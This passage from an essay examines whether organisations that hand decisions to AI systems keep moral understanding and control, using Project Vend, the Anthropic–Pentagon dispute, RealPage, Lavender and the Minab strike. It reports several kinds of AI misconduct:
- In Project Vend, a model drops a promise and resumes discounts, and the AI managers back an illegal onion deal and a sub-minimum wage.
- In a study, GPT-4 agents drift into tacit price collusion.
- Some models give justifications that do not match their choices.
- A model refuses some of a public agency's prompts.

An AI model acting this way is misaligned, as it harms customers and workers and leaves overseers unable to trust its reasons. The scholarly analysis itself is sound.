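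In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that training has taught models to sound morally mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86% appealed to abstract principles, which is typical of the two highest stages. Roughly 20% of people reason at those stages, while most adults appeal to rules and social order instead. The models also reasoned in almost the same way whatever the dilemma.

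That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, since a philosophy lecturer would probably appeal to principles in all six dilemmas too. Kasat and colleagues found, more troublingly, that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, justified their choices with lofty principles that did not fit those choices. In most models, reasons and choices broadly matched, and the mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained to reason.

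Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that if we reserve moral competence for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. On that definition, no number of good answers from a model could count against Storrs-Fox. It is more useful for an organisation to ask whether a model picks out the morally relevant facts in a real file and changes its output because of them. Even the models in these studies, which are older than today's best, could list what matters in a tidy case about as fully as a philosopher, but there is much less evidence that they notice what matters in an untidy one. An office could sensibly use a model to raise considerations its staff have missed, but it would be rash to rely on the model alone to find them.

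### Whether a group's understanding has to come from its people

Even if no current model understands right and wrong, a group might still get such understanding from something other than people, because a whole can have capacities that none of its parts has. List takes this view of conversability, which he calls multiply realisable, meaning that different mechanisms could produce it, much as people can play the same game of chess on a wooden board or on a screen. An AI system has no staff to get conversability from, so it would need another mechanism, but List sees no reason in principle why one could not exist.

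List describes two ways to build it. Engineers could program moral constraints into a system, which would make its behaviour easier to check in advance, but moral philosophers have found it extremely difficult to write morality down as rules. Or they could train the system on many examples of good decisions, as with a self-driving car that learns from thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. Training may match human judgment more closely, but it is harder to verify. List, writing in 2021, did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed.

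His point is correct as far as it goes. If what matters is a working mechanism, an organisation can have human members and still lack one. Michigan's unemployment agency had plenty of staff who could have understood why silence is poor evidence of fraud, but its procedure made no use of their understanding. Still, what is possible in principle is little help to a regulator who has to decide whether a particular company may run a ferry next year. At present, only people have a long record of noticing problems that nobody told them to look for.

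Bhargava and Velasquez object to reasoning from companies to machines at all. They argue that a corporation consists of agents and acts through them, whereas an AI system does neither. List himself notes the related difference that people constitute a company but only cause an AI system to exist, as parents cause a child to exist without being part of the child.

Bhargava and Velasquez doubt corporate blame too, despite this difference. In their view, if the people who brought about a corporate act are responsible for it, the corporation is excused. If none of them is responsible, we still can't conclude that the corporation is. So the human members who give a company its moral understanding can also excuse it by being responsible themselves. One may doubt this excuse, since two parties can both be to blame for the same act, as when a gang leader orders a robbery and a member carries it out.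 But if the argument is right, then as AI systems take over a company's decisions, there are fewer people whose responsibility would excuse it, and the case for blaming it depends more on whether the company itself qualifies as a responsible agent.

Human members also matter to blame in another way. Pettit defends fining a company partly because this gives its shareholders a reason to put checks on its managers. The fine works through people who dislike losing money or feel ashamed of what was done in their name. An automated company would respond to a fine only if somebody had designed it to.

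### Is it enough that people wrote the policy?

Storrs-Fox requires only that a group could have applied its moral understanding to an action, even if it did not. A driver who goes through a red light while daydreaming is culpable because she could have paid attention. Similarly, an office can be culpable for a refusal that nobody considered, provided somebody could have considered it. His argument therefore does not require a person to take part in every decision.

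Sometimes it is clearly enough that people wrote the policy, even if they never see a case. A warehouse owner who rigs a shotgun to the door is to blame for whoever it hits, even if he is asleep at home, because he knew that someone might open the door and decided in advance what would happen. The designers who chose the three-month average are in a similar position with regard to Ana, because they could easily have foreseen that some people work overtime for only one month.

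The policy-writers' understanding covers only the reasons they could have foreseen. Suppose the housing office decides 10,000 claims a year, and 300 of them contain a morally important feature that no sensible policy-writer would have thought of. An AI system decides the ordinary claims and refers unusual ones to caseworkers. It refers 240 of the 300, along with 500 ordinary claims that only look unusual. At 20 minutes each, the caseworkers spend about 247 hours reading these 740 files, compared with more than 3,300 hours if they read all 10,000.

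This seems a good trade-off, but nobody saw the decisive reason in 60 people's cases. If those people can reach someone with the power to change the result, the office can still apply its moral understanding to their claims. If they can only reach the same system again, it can't, and we can at most blame the office for setting things up that way. A right of appeal gives people this access when a decision can be reversed, as a refused rent supplement can. When a decision can't be reversed, they must be able to reach someone with that power before it takes effect.

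An office that keeps people only for the hard cases also depends on the system to decide which cases are hard. To refer the right 240 files, the system has to recognise when a case raises a moral question its instructions don't cover. Kilov and colleagues think the usual tests fail to measure this skill.

It also matters whose policy is being applied. *Governing AI through character* (2026), a study of Anthropic's public documents about Claude, finds that the company's moral judgments are often built in beforehand, through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. The study calls this "moral compression", in which people's disagreements about particular situations become a portable principle or a score. When a housing office uses such a model, some of the moral thinking behind its decisions comes from people who aren't members of the office and have probably never heard of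 its rent supplement. Even if they thought carefully, the office doesn't have their understanding and can't draw on it when Ana asks why one month of overtime should count against her.

### Decisions that call for a person

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that people affected by some decisions are owed a human decision-maker who takes them seriously. This reason for keeping people in decisions does not depend on whether the organisation can be blamed. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer denies cover for a life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for their particular life and who also delivers the news. On this view, an AI system cannot bear the moral weight of such a decision, so leaving the decision to one would wrong the person even if the system always reached the same conclusion as human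 experts.

Susienka argues that such a decision calls for recognition respect, Darwall's term for taking proper account of someone's standing as a person. In her view, it also depends on shared vulnerability, since a judge, unlike a program, could in principle be put on trial. She limits the claim to high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant, and wants public debate to settle which decisions qualify. She adds that people who hand over these decisions also damage themselves, because they lose the capacity to take responsibility for one another.

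If Susienka is right, an organisation that automates such a decision does less of what it owes, however accurate the result. One objection is that most prisoners would probably prefer a correct decision from a machine to a wrong one from a sympathetic judge, if those were the only choices. Her argument gives no way to determine how many extra errors we should accept to have a human decide. It is more persuasive when humans and machines are about equally accurate, or when a person can adopt and answer for a conclusion that software helped to reach. It also counts against many decisions that people make now. If the reports about Cigna are accurate, a doctor who denies 50 claims in ten seconds does not bear the weight of any of them, so a legal right to human oversight would be worth little if reviewers had no time to exercise that oversight.

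Ana's claim for €300 a month is a borderline case. Nobody's life depends on it, but she might lose her home without the money. She might reasonably accept a program's approval without hearing from a person, but still expect a person to explain a refusal.

### Replacing a company's staff one at a time

Suppose Chez Louis now has 40 staff and replaces one of them every month with an AI system that does the job at least as well. Occasionally, someone writes to complain that Chez Louis's flour supplier mistreats farm workers.

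The bakery might begin by replacing the staff who do bookkeeping, packing and deliveries with software. After 30 months, the ten people who remain read complaints, buy flour and run the business. A complaint still reaches somebody who understands why mistreating workers is wrong and who can change supplier. Although three-quarters of the staff are now software, the bakery seems just as fit for blame as it was at the start.

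Now suppose the bakery begins with those ten people instead. After ten months, 30 people remain, all of them packing biscuits or driving vans. An AI system reads the complaint, checks it against the sourcing policy and renews the contract. Any of the drivers could have seen what was wrong with that, but none of them heard about the complaint or could have done anything about it. On Storrs-Fox's view, the bakery is probably not culpable for renewing the contract, even though three-quarters of its staff are human. A rule requiring companies to employ a minimum share of people would not address this problem.

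If the replacements continue, there seems to be no single month in which a responsible company becomes blameless. This is a reason to think that a group's fitness for blame comes in degrees, as Coates and Swenson hold that individual responsibility does. A group becomes less fit for blame as complaints take longer to reach someone who understands them, and as that person has less time and power to act.

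After 40 months nobody is left. Suppose the bakery still answers every complaint exactly as its staff would have. On List's view, it can still be a moral agent if its answers come from a mechanism that really responds to reasons. On Storrs-Fox's view, it is not a moral agent if the systems have no moral understanding of their own. On Hormio's account, the bakery might still express a moral position through its sourcing policy, but without members it could not take in new moral considerations.

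Familiar complaints can't settle this disagreement, because a good imitation would handle them perfectly. A new kind of wrong would be a better test. Suppose a customer writes that the bakery's pricing system has begun to charge more for cakes when an order mentions a funeral, and no policy covers this. If the automated bakery recognised that it was exploiting people's grief, stopped, and looked for other customers it had treated in the same way, it would be hard to insist that it lacked everything that matters to blame. If it treated the letter as a routine pricing query, its excellent replies to complaints about flour would look like something it had inherited from its former staff.

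De Haan points out that groups can cause their own moral incapacity, and that if incapacity exempts them from responsibility, the responsibility gaps that corporate blame was meant to close open up again. A natural answer is to blame the bakery for losing its moral understanding, as we blame a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at midnight, for having started drinking at eight. But the bakery never decided to give up its moral understanding. It made 40 staffing decisions, each sensible on its own. The comparison would be fairer if the bakery had to check, before each replacement, that complaints would still reach someone who could understand them and act.

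### Project Vend and Diella

Anthropic has tested an AI manager in a very small shop, though nobody has yet taken the people out of a large company. In Project Vend, which it ran with the testing company Andon Labs, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It turned down requests for harmful items but responded less well to argument. When an employee asked why it offered a discount to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers, it praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

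Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models and an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash above Claudius, the business had largely stopped losing money and had expanded to New York and London. But both AI managers favoured a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading onion futures. Claudius also proposed paying a security guard $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The AI chief executive added a layer of management but was not a reliable source of objections, and the people who did object were customers with no role in the business. The stakes were tiny, many customers were trying to trick the AI, and models have improved a great deal since, so the case illustrates the problem but can hardly be used to measure it.

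Albania, by contrast, gave an AI system a minister's title while people kept the responsibility. Diella was a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services until September 2025, when the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a "minister" who would make public procurement free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In List's terms, a human being had the authorising role from the start. The government did not explain at the time which officials would check Diella's decisions, or how. Without that information, one cannot judge whether anyone's moral understanding could inform the decision on a particular tender.

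In December 2025 a court placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging there. The allegations concerned people's conduct, not Diella's outputs. Software that scores every bid impartially offers little protection if an official can write the tender conditions to suit one bidder.

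## Control: whether the decision is still the organisation's own

Even if people in an organisation understand right and wrong, they may have very little influence on a decision. Suppose Ana's housing office rents its model from a software company, which trained the model, chose what it won't do, and will decide when to replace it. If the office refuses an application because of the model's output, that is still the office's decision, because its routine lets the output determine the outcome. But List's control condition also requires that the office's own beliefs and goals made the difference to what it did, and with a rented model, the supplier's beliefs and goals might have made the difference instead.

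### Making a mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to be the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons. Imagine that a scientist secretly puts a device in a man's brain, which weighs reasons and settles what he does. It might respond to reasons better than he used to, but it would be odd to blame him for the results. Fischer and Ravizza's explanation is that he never took responsibility for acting on such a mechanism. On their account, people take responsibility when they meet three conditions:

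1. They see themselves as agents whose choices have effects in the world.
2. They accept that others may fairly praise, blame or resent them for those choices.
3. They base both beliefs on suitable evidence, such as what happens when they act.

Most people learn in childhood to take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as habit or ordinary deliberation, rather than for each act separately. A driver can therefore answer for a careless turn she never thought about. An organisation such as the housing office could likewise take responsibility for a model when adopting it, and then answer for every refusal that follows, including those nobody read.

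The weak point of the account is that people could apparently escape blame by refusing to see themselves as fair targets of it. Organisations have an obvious motive to try this, as Air Canada did when it disowned its chatbot. We should therefore judge whether an organisation has made a model its own by what it does, not by how it describes itself. Four requirements seem reasonable for a model that it bought or rented:

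- Someone with the authority to choose it knew what it was for and where it tends to fail.
- The organisation tests it on its own cases, before relying on it and whenever it changes.
- The organisation can change how the model handles its cases, or overrule it.
- The organisation can stop using it and still do its job.

Testing a new version involves checking which decisions change, as well as whether accuracy improves. Suppose the office keeps 500 old claims for which its officials have agreed on the right answer. The current model gets 470 right and its replacement gets 475, so the supplier can truthfully call the new version an improvement. But the replacement may have corrected 20 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. If most of the new mistakes affect seasonal workers, the office is about to adopt a policy towards them that nobody there chose.

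Organisations have always relied on judgments they did not make. Chez Louis follows food-safety standards that its managers didn't write, has an outside auditor check its accounts, and takes a lawyer's advice about its lease. Nobody thinks it has lost its agency as a result. This suggests that an organisation can keep its agency without building its own tools or understanding their inner workings. But the bakery meets the four requirements with its lawyer, because it chose her and can question her advice, reject it or hire someone else. A model is even easier to test, since the bakery can try it on 500 old cases before adopting it, which it couldn't ask of a lawyer. The problem arises when an organisation can neither change a model nor do without it.

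### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) say in *Artificial agents* that an agent has a control gap when its actual control over what it causes is less than the moral control it ought to have, or at least emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without this ability can emulate moral control by behaving as if it had it. The definition covers both machines and organisations. A self-driving car has a control gap if its makers did not prepare it for certain unexpected events, and so does a company that has grown so fast that its management structure no longer works.

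How much control is enough depends on risk. On this account, an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of that type. The standard may be stricter for machines than for people, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person may still have a control gap.

A responsibility gap concerns blame for something that has already happened, whereas a control gap can exist before anything goes wrong. Suppose the housing office's model would refuse anyone whose payslips are in a foreign language, but no such person has applied yet. The office already has a control gap, although there is no harm to blame anyone for. If such a person does apply and loses their home, the managers who never tested the model on foreign payslips may be fully to blame, in which case there would be a control gap but no responsibility gap.

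Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame cannot be fitting when there is nobody to blame. At most, this shows that fitting blame must have some target. The target could be the company itself, even if none of its members is at fault, as defenders of corporate blame argue.

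They explain more convincingly why people see responsibility gaps too readily. Some harms, like the injuries in List's stampede, are nobody's fault. In other cases the blame belongs to "enablers", such as designers, managers and regulators, who were not present. A caseworker may have a good excuse for approving a wrong refusal because her manager gave her 20 seconds to read the file, but the manager does not share that excuse.

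Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that there is a duty to close control gaps because these gaps endanger people. They call it a second-order duty, since its purpose is to enable an agent to fulfil its other duties. They describe four ways to close a gap. Two increase control, either by turning the agent into a moral agent or by giving people meaningful control over it, which requires them to understand how to influence it and not merely to watch it. The other two reduce how much control the agent needs, through built-in safety barriers or outside rules on where it may operate. The housing office could train caseworkers to question the model, delay every refusal by 14 days so that claimants can object, or follow a law that bars the model from eviction cases.

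Software can close control gaps too. One of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's examples of a safety barrier is a program with hard limits on the financial risks employees can take. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses that grew to more than £800 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded his trades, so head office's rules did little to restrain him. A limit in a system he could not alter would have made the trading more the bank's own. A chain with 200 shops gains control in a similar way when software makes every shop apply head office's refund policy. But if head office rents that software, it may gain control over the shops while giving up some to the supplier.

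### Depending on a supplier

Suppliers retire and replace models on their own timetable, so an office that uses a model over the internet may lose access to the version it tested. It could avoid this by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but it would then need staff to maintain it, and the model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

The supplier also decides what a model will refuse to do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to solve the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge, Rita Lin, saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. But Anthropic's general judgment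 about what is safe to answer had limited a public body's work, and the agency needed Anthropic's help to change that.

Staff notice a refusal, but they may miss a model's tendency to favour one reading of a vague phrase. The models in the Polish disability study, for example, took "basic life needs" to mean mainly survival and self-care. An office can correct this with its own written instructions if someone there notices the model's reading and disagrees with it.

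A right to end the contract gives an organisation little control if nobody can do the work without the system. Suppose the housing office can leave at one month's notice but needs six months to hire and train caseworkers. At 10,000 claims a year, five months with neither the system nor trained caseworkers would create a backlog of more than 4,000 claims. The supplier could therefore raise its price or change the model, and the office would probably have to accept.

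### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and its supplier Anthropic went to court over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

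The Department's argument was about who decides. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that a military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it relies on for critical missions reserves control over lawful uses.

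Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

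On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new clause. He said that if it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the Department then told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

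Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the Department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute in that case concerned sabotage by adversaries, not open disagreement over a contract.

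In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the second statute, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department may keep Claude out of its supply chain. The September ruling does not revive Trump's order to other agencies or the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic,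 which rested on different authority.

The Department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting a security clearance, and it tested every new Claude model before using it. Once a model was running on the Department's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic's own head of public sector work gave this evidence, but the government did not rebut it. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government's lawyers later said that such access was not the Department's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

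That worry is harder to dismiss, because tests may miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, and the buyer cannot determine a model's values by inspecting its inner workings. "This is a fundamental black box," said Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others. The difference was that the Department no longer trusted Anthropic. Loss of trust is a good reason to change supplier, and Lin agreed that the Department could choose whichever supplier it liked. The legal dispute is over whether it could also treat Anthropic as a security threat.

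A limit that both sides know in advance affects group agency differently from a say in each decision. Under Anthropic's terms, the Department had fewer options but still chose among them, much like an army that buys aircraft from another country on condition that it not use them against a certain neighbour. If officers had to phone a company for permission during an operation, the company would have a role in the military's decision procedure. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond setting the limits. Michael's account of the December meeting, if accurate, suggests that exceptions to those limits might have required its further involvement.

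Lin also thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the Department's case, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. This is a strong point about sabotage, but dependence on a supplier can make that supplier both essential and risky. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, while the Department allowed itself up to 180 days, which suggests that the Department had built Claude more deeply into its work.

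If a supplier's terms prevent unjust surveillance, the state does more of what it owes its citizens, and in that sense such limits make it a better bearer of duties. But the restraint comes from the supplier, so it is little evidence of the state's own fitness to bear duties, and it may disappear when the state buys from someone else. A department that insists on "all lawful uses" gives up that protection and takes on more of the responsibility, because it can hardly blame the supplier for failing to stop it.

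### Two firms with the same model

Control is also in doubt when two rival organisations hand the same decision to one system. Suppose Chez Louis and the bakery across the street each ask the same model to set the price of a loaf. A loaf costs €2 to make, and each bakery can charge €3 or €4. The table shows Chez Louis's daily profit, and the rival's profits are symmetrical.

| | Rival charges €3 | Rival charges €4 |
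|---|---|---|
| Chez Louis charges €3 | €100 | €170 |
| Chez Louis charges €4 | €20 | €160 |

Whatever the rival does, Chez Louis earns more that day by charging €3. Two managers who decide separately and think only of today will therefore both charge €3 and earn €100 each. But if the model expects to give both bakeries the same answer, it only has to compare the €100 each earns when both charge €3 with the €160 each earns when both charge €4. It might then recommend €4 to both. Customers would pay as much as if the bakers had secretly agreed on the price, even though the bakers had never spoken.

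The best-known dispute of this kind concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, it agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to stop using rivals' non-public data when recommending rents, and to train its models on non-public data only if it was at least a year old.

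Renters had separately sued RealPage and many landlords, and in December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main part of their case proceed. He gave most weight to the fact that each landlord had handed over its own data knowing that its rivals would do the same and that RealPage would use all of it. On this reasoning, each landlord was still a separate decision-maker because it had decided to join, and it could not escape blame by pointing out that the software chose the rent. A similar claim by hotel guests in Las Vegas failed in August 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled that competing hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The guests did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

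Language models make the question harder because they can keep prices high without any pooling. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. Prices rose less when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

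GPT-4 is now old, and real markets have more firms and less predictable customers. High prices also don't prove there was only one decision-maker, because human managers who watch each other's prices can reach the same result. The effect of the instructions is more informative, because it suggests that a firm can influence what its agent does, and so has some control over the price, if it knows how much the wording matters. A manager who copies the supplier's standard instructions probably doesn't know this.

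The bakeries could test how separate their decisions are by changing one thing at a time. Suppose Chez Louis tells its copy of the model that it wants to win customers from across the street, while the other bakery's instructions stay the same. If only Chez Louis's price falls at first, the bakeries are making separate decisions with the same tool, as two shops might when they share an accountant. If both prices fall before the rival could have seen the new price, or if neither moves, a single procedure is setting prices for both. Each bakery would still be to blame if it kept using that procedure after learning this.

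## Military targeting: whether approval in seconds is a decision

A bakery that leaves its prices to a model can lower them again the next morning. An army cannot take back a missile, so many of its duties under the law of armed conflict fall on the people who plan an attack, before anyone fires. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets these duties out most fully. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept that the basic duties bind them as customary law. Planners must:

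1. Verify the target: do everything feasible to check that it is military.
2. Take precautions: choose weapons, methods and timing that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible.
3. Judge proportionality: refuse an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
4. Cancel if the facts change: stop or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm would be excessive.

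"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew under fire may have only seconds to check what is shooting at it, but a government that chooses when to start a war can check its targets beforehand, so it has much less excuse for haste.

Each duty requires information, time and someone able to stop the attack. Suppose planners want to bomb a warehouse that they think holds missiles, and there is a block of flats behind it.

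| Duty | Information | Time | Someone able to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Recent pictures, and who uses the building | To compare new pictures with old ones | An analyst who can take the site off the list |
| Take precautions | When the flats are emptiest, and how far the blast reaches | To compare weapons and hours | A planner who can change either |
| Judge proportionality | How many people will be near, and what losing the missiles would cost the enemy | To weigh one against the other | A commander who can refuse |
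| Cancel | What has changed since approval | Enough between the news and the impact | Someone who can still reach the crew |

An army can have time to review a target without having current information about it, or have current information without being able to call off the strike. An analyst with a whole afternoon will still approve a strike on a school if the only picture in the file was taken before the building became a school. A newer picture won't prevent the strike if it arrives when nobody can reach the crew.

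### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, that Israel's army had used an AI system named Lavender to pick out people to kill in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

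The officers said intelligence staff had checked several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender was correct in about 90% of cases. After this, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check on each target was mainly to make sure the target was a man.

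At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the check had to catch about 3,700 people listed by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people wrongly killed. Because the armed wings had no women, a woman's name or voice revealed an error. But checking the target's sex could not reveal the mistakes the officers described about men, such as police officers, relatives of militants, and people who had inherited a militant's phone.

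The officers' accounts raise doubts about the other duties too. In the war's first weeks, they said, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A ceiling like that can be part of a proportionality judgment if somebody still weighs each attack below it, but if every such attack goes ahead, nobody has compared the expected harm with what that attack would gain. Officers also said they often bombed men at home at night, and sometimes hit the family when the man was elsewhere because nobody had checked again before the strike.

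The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that its rules require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records, and the anonymous officers may have exaggerated or seen only one unit's practice. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An organisation's routine practice is better evidence of how it decides than its written rules, so if the officers were truthful, the army could not rebut their account by citing its directives.

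If they were, the officer with 20 seconds decided very little, but someone more senior had made a much larger decision, with enough time and information, to accept a 10% error rate in choosing whom to kill. The army therefore kept its ability to decide, but used it once for thousands of people. The law requires planners to verify each target, and checking a sample doesn't do that, because it shows roughly how many names are wrong but not which ones.

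### A thousand targets in a day

The American case is larger, but it is less clear how long approvals took. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir.

Maven combines satellite pictures, radar and other intelligence in one program. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and recommend munitions. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials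 said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That would be the time per target only if a single team had handled them all, one after another, and had begun when the war did. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each had 20 targets and could give each one 72 minutes. Planners also choose many targets long before a war. If two analysts had spent an hour each on every target, that would have been 2,000 hours of work, which 250 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The count is therefore compatible with careful review and with almost none. To tell which it was, an investigator would need records of:

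- when each reviewer opened and closed each target's file, and how many reviewers saw it;
- the date of the newest picture or report that they looked at;
- how many proposed targets they rejected or changed, and why;
- how long before impact someone last checked the target, and who could still have called off the attack.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, offers a better clue than the count. He said AI let American forces carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with significantly fewer analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. If strikes doubled and the number of analysts halved, analysts would have a quarter as much time for each target. This may do no harm if the software has taken over searching and typing, but it is more worrying if people had used the lost time to argue about what a building was. Steven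 Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks reviewers now have "exceedingly small" windows of time and that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media have given higher figures, and nobody has produced a final count.

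The school was on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but there was plenty of evidence that it was a school. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) notes that the school had a website and that a wall went up at the site between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures also showed a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

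In September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission also held that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

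"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information, and the White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility for the strike. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told Congress only that the attack "correlated" with an American one.

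The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, according to an official cited by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. The official said the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

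Leaks give a fairly consistent account of what went wrong. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the preliminary findings said that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises a Los Angeles Times report that the main failures were a missed note and systems that did not exchange data. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. If this is right, the failure resembles Townsend Thoresen's before the ferry disaster.

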